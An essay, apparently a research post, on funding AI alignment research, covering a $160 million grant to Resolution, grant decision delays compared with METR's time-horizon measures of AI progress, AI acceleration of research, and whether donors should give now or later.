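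Junior researchers object that Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders say this could unintentionally reduce opportunities for junior researchers. If Resolution hires mentors away from universities and small nonprofits, those places will have fewer people to train newcomers. The founders consider this a real loss because they think new ideas will be even more valuable once AI can do routine research.

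Some of this may change, since Gillen's team plans to take interns and junior researchers later. At least one founder is also involved in a training programme, as MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* page lists him under founding and field-building. Resolution has asked for ideas about postdoc-like jobs for young researchers with their own plans. If it reserved one place in ten for them, it would have up to eight junior posts when fully staffed.

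### Other uses for $160 million

The grant is more than four times the total that the Long-Term Future Fund gave away. The same sum could support hundreds of separate projects, and spreading it widely is appealing if nobody knows which approach to alignment will work.

Finding hundreds of good projects would take far more staff time, however, and Coefficient Giving is shorter of staff time than of money. At the average size of its 2025 technical grants, $160 million would pay for about 200 grants. If each took 20 hours to assess, the work would occupy one grantmaker for two years. With a single grant, Resolution's research directors do much of the choosing instead, and the field gets a wide range of projects only if they back different ideas. Funders don't appoint these directors, but their appointment is therefore one of the most important funding decisions in alignment research.

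The more basic objection is that some of the money should go towards slowing AI down. Gillen generally considers that a higher priority than technical safety work, even though he has joined Resolution to do technical work. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy, and if staff time limits its giving more than money does, the grant to Resolution probably did little to reduce its policy funding. The two aims can also support each other. If researchers proved that a method AI companies rely on will fail for more capable systems, the field would know to try something else, and governments would have a concrete reason to ask the companies to wait.

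## Grant delays set against the pace of AI progress

Resolution waited six weeks for its $160 million, while an ordinary NIH applicant usually waits 10 to 12 months. The table compares the main programmes.

| Mechanism | Decision time | Duration | Who decides | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH R01 grants | Usually 10–12 months, deadline to award | 4–5 years | Outside reviewers and NIH | Projects with aims fixed in advance |
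| HHMI appointments | No figure | 5 years, now 7 | HHMI | Highly cited work on more varied topics |
| Fast Grants | 2 days promised, later 14 | Results within 6 months | 20 scientists | Obvious, urgent projects |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Median 29 days, mean 54 | Often 3–12 months | Part-time managers | Individual research and retraining |
| OpenAI's 2023 call | 4 weeks promised after the deadline | 1 year for students | OpenAI's alignment team | Experiments on OpenAI's topics |
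| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About 14 weeks, by its targets | 6 months to 2 years | Its grantmakers | Experiments on current models |
| UK Alignment Project | 10 weeks planned after the deadline, public after 23 | 4 months to 2 years | UK AISI's experts, then a panel | Theory from several disciplines, among other work |
| Prizes | After the work is finished | None | Judges or a measured score | Essays, ideas and datasets |
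| Fellowships | Up to 83 days at OpenAI | 3–5 months, often longer at MATS | Mentors and staff | Short experiments, trained researchers |
| Coefficient Giving's large grants | 12 days and 6 weeks in two cases | 2–3 years where stated | Usually one investigator and one approver | Whatever the organisation's leaders choose |

Some of these times are from records of past grants, and others are what funders promise. The kind of work a funder typically supports also depends on who applied, as well as on how the funder chose. Even so, long grants clearly don't have to be slow to award.

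### How quickly AI models are improving

How much a delay matters depends partly on how much AI changes in the meantime. The best-known measure of that change comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, which may be much longer than the model takes.

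METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits the curve ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are fitted constants. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 7 and β = 1 would have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes but an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, because it succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks.

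GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. She puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or three doublings a year, which is closer to the recent pace.

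The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR lacked a valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

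The newest models are the hardest to measure because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon doubled in about two months according to the central estimates, but it barely grew after Opus 4.5 if the true value is at the bottom of the interval. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

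METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

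Real research may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation for September 2026 gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models on both measures. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. A four-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable estimate for well-defined software tasks, but probably too fast for research as a whole.

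### What a delay means in doublings

If a measure doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of L months. With a four-month doubling time, a seven-month delay gives a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. The table also shows a seven-month doubling time, which roughly matches Cotra's longer trend.

| Delay | Example | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
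|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | Approval of Tsimerman's institute | 1.07-fold | 1.04-fold |
| Six weeks | Resolution's grant | 1.3-fold | 1.15-fold |
| Seven months | Alignment Project, from launch to awards | 3.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 20 months | The slow end of NIAID's typical range for a first R01 | 32-fold | 7.2-fold |

The choice of doubling time hardly changes the estimated progress over the two short delays, but it makes a large difference over the 20-month delay. Even the slower trend implies that after 20 months the researcher would start work with very different models from those she had when she applied.

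A longer horizon does not by itself make a proposal obsolete, however. Eva Silverstein's plan to study how training procedures choose between solutions is about as useful with this year's models as with last year's. The models did poorly at designing tests, which suggests that a proposal for a good new test would also still be worth funding, as long as the researcher could run it on the latest models.

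Equal multiples don't represent equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a 3.4-fold rise can mean a large or a small change in what models can do.

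A grant's terms also affect how much harm a delay does. Suppose a researcher proposes to test whether a particular model hides its reasoning, and the developer replaces that model before her money arrives. She may lose only a few days if she can switch to the new model without asking for approval, but if the grant ties her to the old one, she may spend six months on a question that few people still ask.

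### Findings that age and work that lasts

Results about particular models can go out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, after the release of Opus 4.6, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. She had followed the subject closely for years, so her error came more from the speed of change than from a lack of knowledge. The Inverse Scaling Prize's findings also went out of date quickly, because larger models reversed the pattern on most of the winning tasks.

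Tests can become outdated faster than the methods behind them. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025 and later moved to a larger set of tasks, but by May 2026 that set was also nearly too easy for the best models. Its basic method, comparing models with people on timed tasks, was still in use in November. A funder who took seven months to approve a new set of tasks might miss half of the set's useful life, but a better way of estimating how long tasks take people would still be useful after the tasks had changed.

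Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is an alignment method that has lasted through several generations of models, partly because it also made them more useful to customers. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique and credits Geoffrey Irving with an important early role in establishing it at OpenAI and DeepMind. But one success can't show how often alignment methods last, and people may be unable to judge the answers of much more capable systems.

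A researcher's training can also outlast a project, as Joseph Bloom's path from small donations to UK AISI suggests. Theory may last longest, because new models don't make a correct proof wrong, although companies may start building models that don't fit its assumptions.

Delay can make even lasting work arrive too late to use. A mathematical result that takes three years is still valid when it arrives, but it can't help developers who must decide in two. A seven-month wait can therefore harm theoretical work too, and how much depends more on when people need the answer than on how often new models appear.

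### How faster research raises the relative cost of waiting

AI assistance shortens the research but not necessarily the wait for money. If a grant takes L months to arrive, the research would take R months without AI, and AI speeds it up by a factor of s, then waiting takes up L/(L + R/s) of the total time. The table uses a six-month wait for a project that would take a year without AI.

| Speed-up from AI | Months of research | Share of total time spent waiting |
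|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 33% |
| 1.4 times | 8.6 | 41% |
| 2 times | 6 | 50% |
| 3 times | 4 | 60% |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 83% |

Tripling the speed of research cuts the whole process from 18 months to 10, so a researcher who needs a new grant for every project completes only 1.8 times as many projects. Over five years she would finish six instead of three and a third. If she waited only two weeks for each grant, she would finish about 13. A multi-year grant to her organisation would have a similar effect, because she could start each new project without applying again.

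Nobody has good figures for how much AI speeds up alignment research outside the companies. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

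The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed this, but outsiders still cannot check much of the reasoning.

Individual researchers may be speeding up by far more than this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup without more computing power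 takes four to nine times the labour.

Cotra raises this to roughly ten because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. She calls the figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR, though she did not take part in the assessment or see what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI's evidence is more mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than this because of bottlenecks elsewhere.

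AI models probably speed up alignment researchers outside AI companies less than they speed up Anthropic's staff, who can use models the company hasn't released. Much alignment work also depends on judgement, which models are weaker at. A speed-up of two or three times seems plausible for experiments with clear results, with a much smaller one for deciding which experiments matter.

Researchers also need money to benefit from coding agents. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on them. At that rate, the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $37,000 would last less than two days. Few outside researchers need that much, but those waiting for a grant may be working without tools that would make them faster.

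### When a delay does less harm

A slower decision can be worthwhile if it leads to better choices. In the earlier example, a ten-month review found projects worth 100 units on average, while a two-week review found projects worth 80. If projects lose a constant percentage of their value each month instead of a fixed amount, the two-week review is better when their value halves in less than about 30 months. Most tests of particular models probably lose half their value sooner than that, but good theory may not.

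A funder could make many of its decisions sooner without judging proposals less carefully, because not all of the wait is spent on review. In the 23 weeks between the Alignment Project's deadline and its announcement, help from expert sponsors may have improved the proposals, but waiting for a summit could not have improved them.

Funders can also learn by waiting. ARIA avoided committing £18 million to a machine-learning team after its director concluded that AI companies would soon supply much of what the team was meant to build. The case for waiting is stronger when AI tools are improving, because later research may be cheaper as well as better informed.

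Suppose a project would take a researcher 12 months with today's tools, and new tools in six months will triple her speed. If she starts now, she does half the work before the tools arrive and finishes the rest in two months, at month eight. If her grant takes six months to arrive, she starts with the new tools and finishes at month ten. The six-month wait delays the project by only two months, because the new tools let her do the first half of the work in two months instead of six. The funder also pays her for four months instead of eight.

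The prospect of better tools is a good reason to postpone some routine work, but not to keep applicants waiting for an answer. A funder can tell a researcher within two weeks that it will pay her from June, so that she can plan around that. If she can't pay her rent before then and takes another job, the funder loses what it would have saved by waiting.

Researchers with several grants may hardly notice a delay, as was the case for NIH laboratories with more than one R01. L in the formula should therefore be the length of time that work stops. This can be close to zero for a professor who starts a project with other money, but it may be the whole wait for an independent researcher with no savings. A funder with limited staff could do more good by speeding up decisions for applicants with no other funding than by speeding up every decision equally.

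People and access to models may also be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution expects some of the most advanced models to stay unavailable to most outsiders for significant periods. Suppose a researcher needs both a grant, which takes two months, and access to an unreleased model, which takes five. If she applies for both at once, cutting the grant decision to two weeks won't let her start sooner.

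But funding can ease some of these shortages by paying for longer-term jobs and better security. Both take time to arrange, so there is reason to provide the money early, even if the organisation can't spend it all at once. Faster grants help least when the shortage is of experienced judgement, which takes years to develop.

### Giving now or later

Donors must similarly choose how much to give this year and how much to save. If a donor's investments earn 7% a year, $100 today becomes $107 next year. Waiting buys more research only if the usefulness of each dollar falls by less than about 6.5% over the year. In a field where knowledge is improving and no deadline is near, waiting may well be better. A donor may also wait because she can't yet tell good alignment work from work that mainly makes AI more capable.

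This calculation changes if the deadline may be near. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised its estimates of the speed of AI progress after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

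They published quickly and warned that their model might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Their forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR could not publish most of its evidence. Naam's comparison gives a reason to expect slower progress in real research. However, Cotra's January estimates proved too low within two months, which is a reason not to dismiss the forecast.

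Timing can matter to a donor even if she is unsure when alignment results would come too late. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that results finished after 2027 will be too late to be useful. A project worth 100 units if it finishes in time is then worth 50 on average if it finishes after 2027. To make up for that, waiting would have to double what her money achieves, and no ordinary investment return does that in a year.

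Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for spending more now. It thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, and it expects a wave of new donations. Groups that have already grown could use those donations well, so it considers money received today worth more than money received in two years. Later donors may also be able to fund established groups easily, which makes a dollar for a new group more valuable now.

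Better AI is also an argument for saving some of the money. If AI systems can soon do much of the research, a donor will get far more of it by buying computing power then than by hiring people now. Resolution says most of its expected impact depends on automating research successfully, which will take a great deal of computing. It wants to be ready to raise at least ten times its initial target if its early work succeeds. A donor who gave after Resolution had shown its methods worked would be better informed than one who gives now.

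But someone has to develop those methods first, and saved money can't quickly buy experienced staff or a trustworthy way of checking AI-written research. A donor who expects automation therefore has reason to fund people, organisations and methods early and keep some money for computing. Saving is also risky if the donor's wealth is tied to AI companies.

One Coefficient Giving team, which Claire Zabel started last year, plans for the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. The organization's other AI teams spread their work across different possible dates, and it thinks most of its work would be worthwhile even if transformative AI took much longer.
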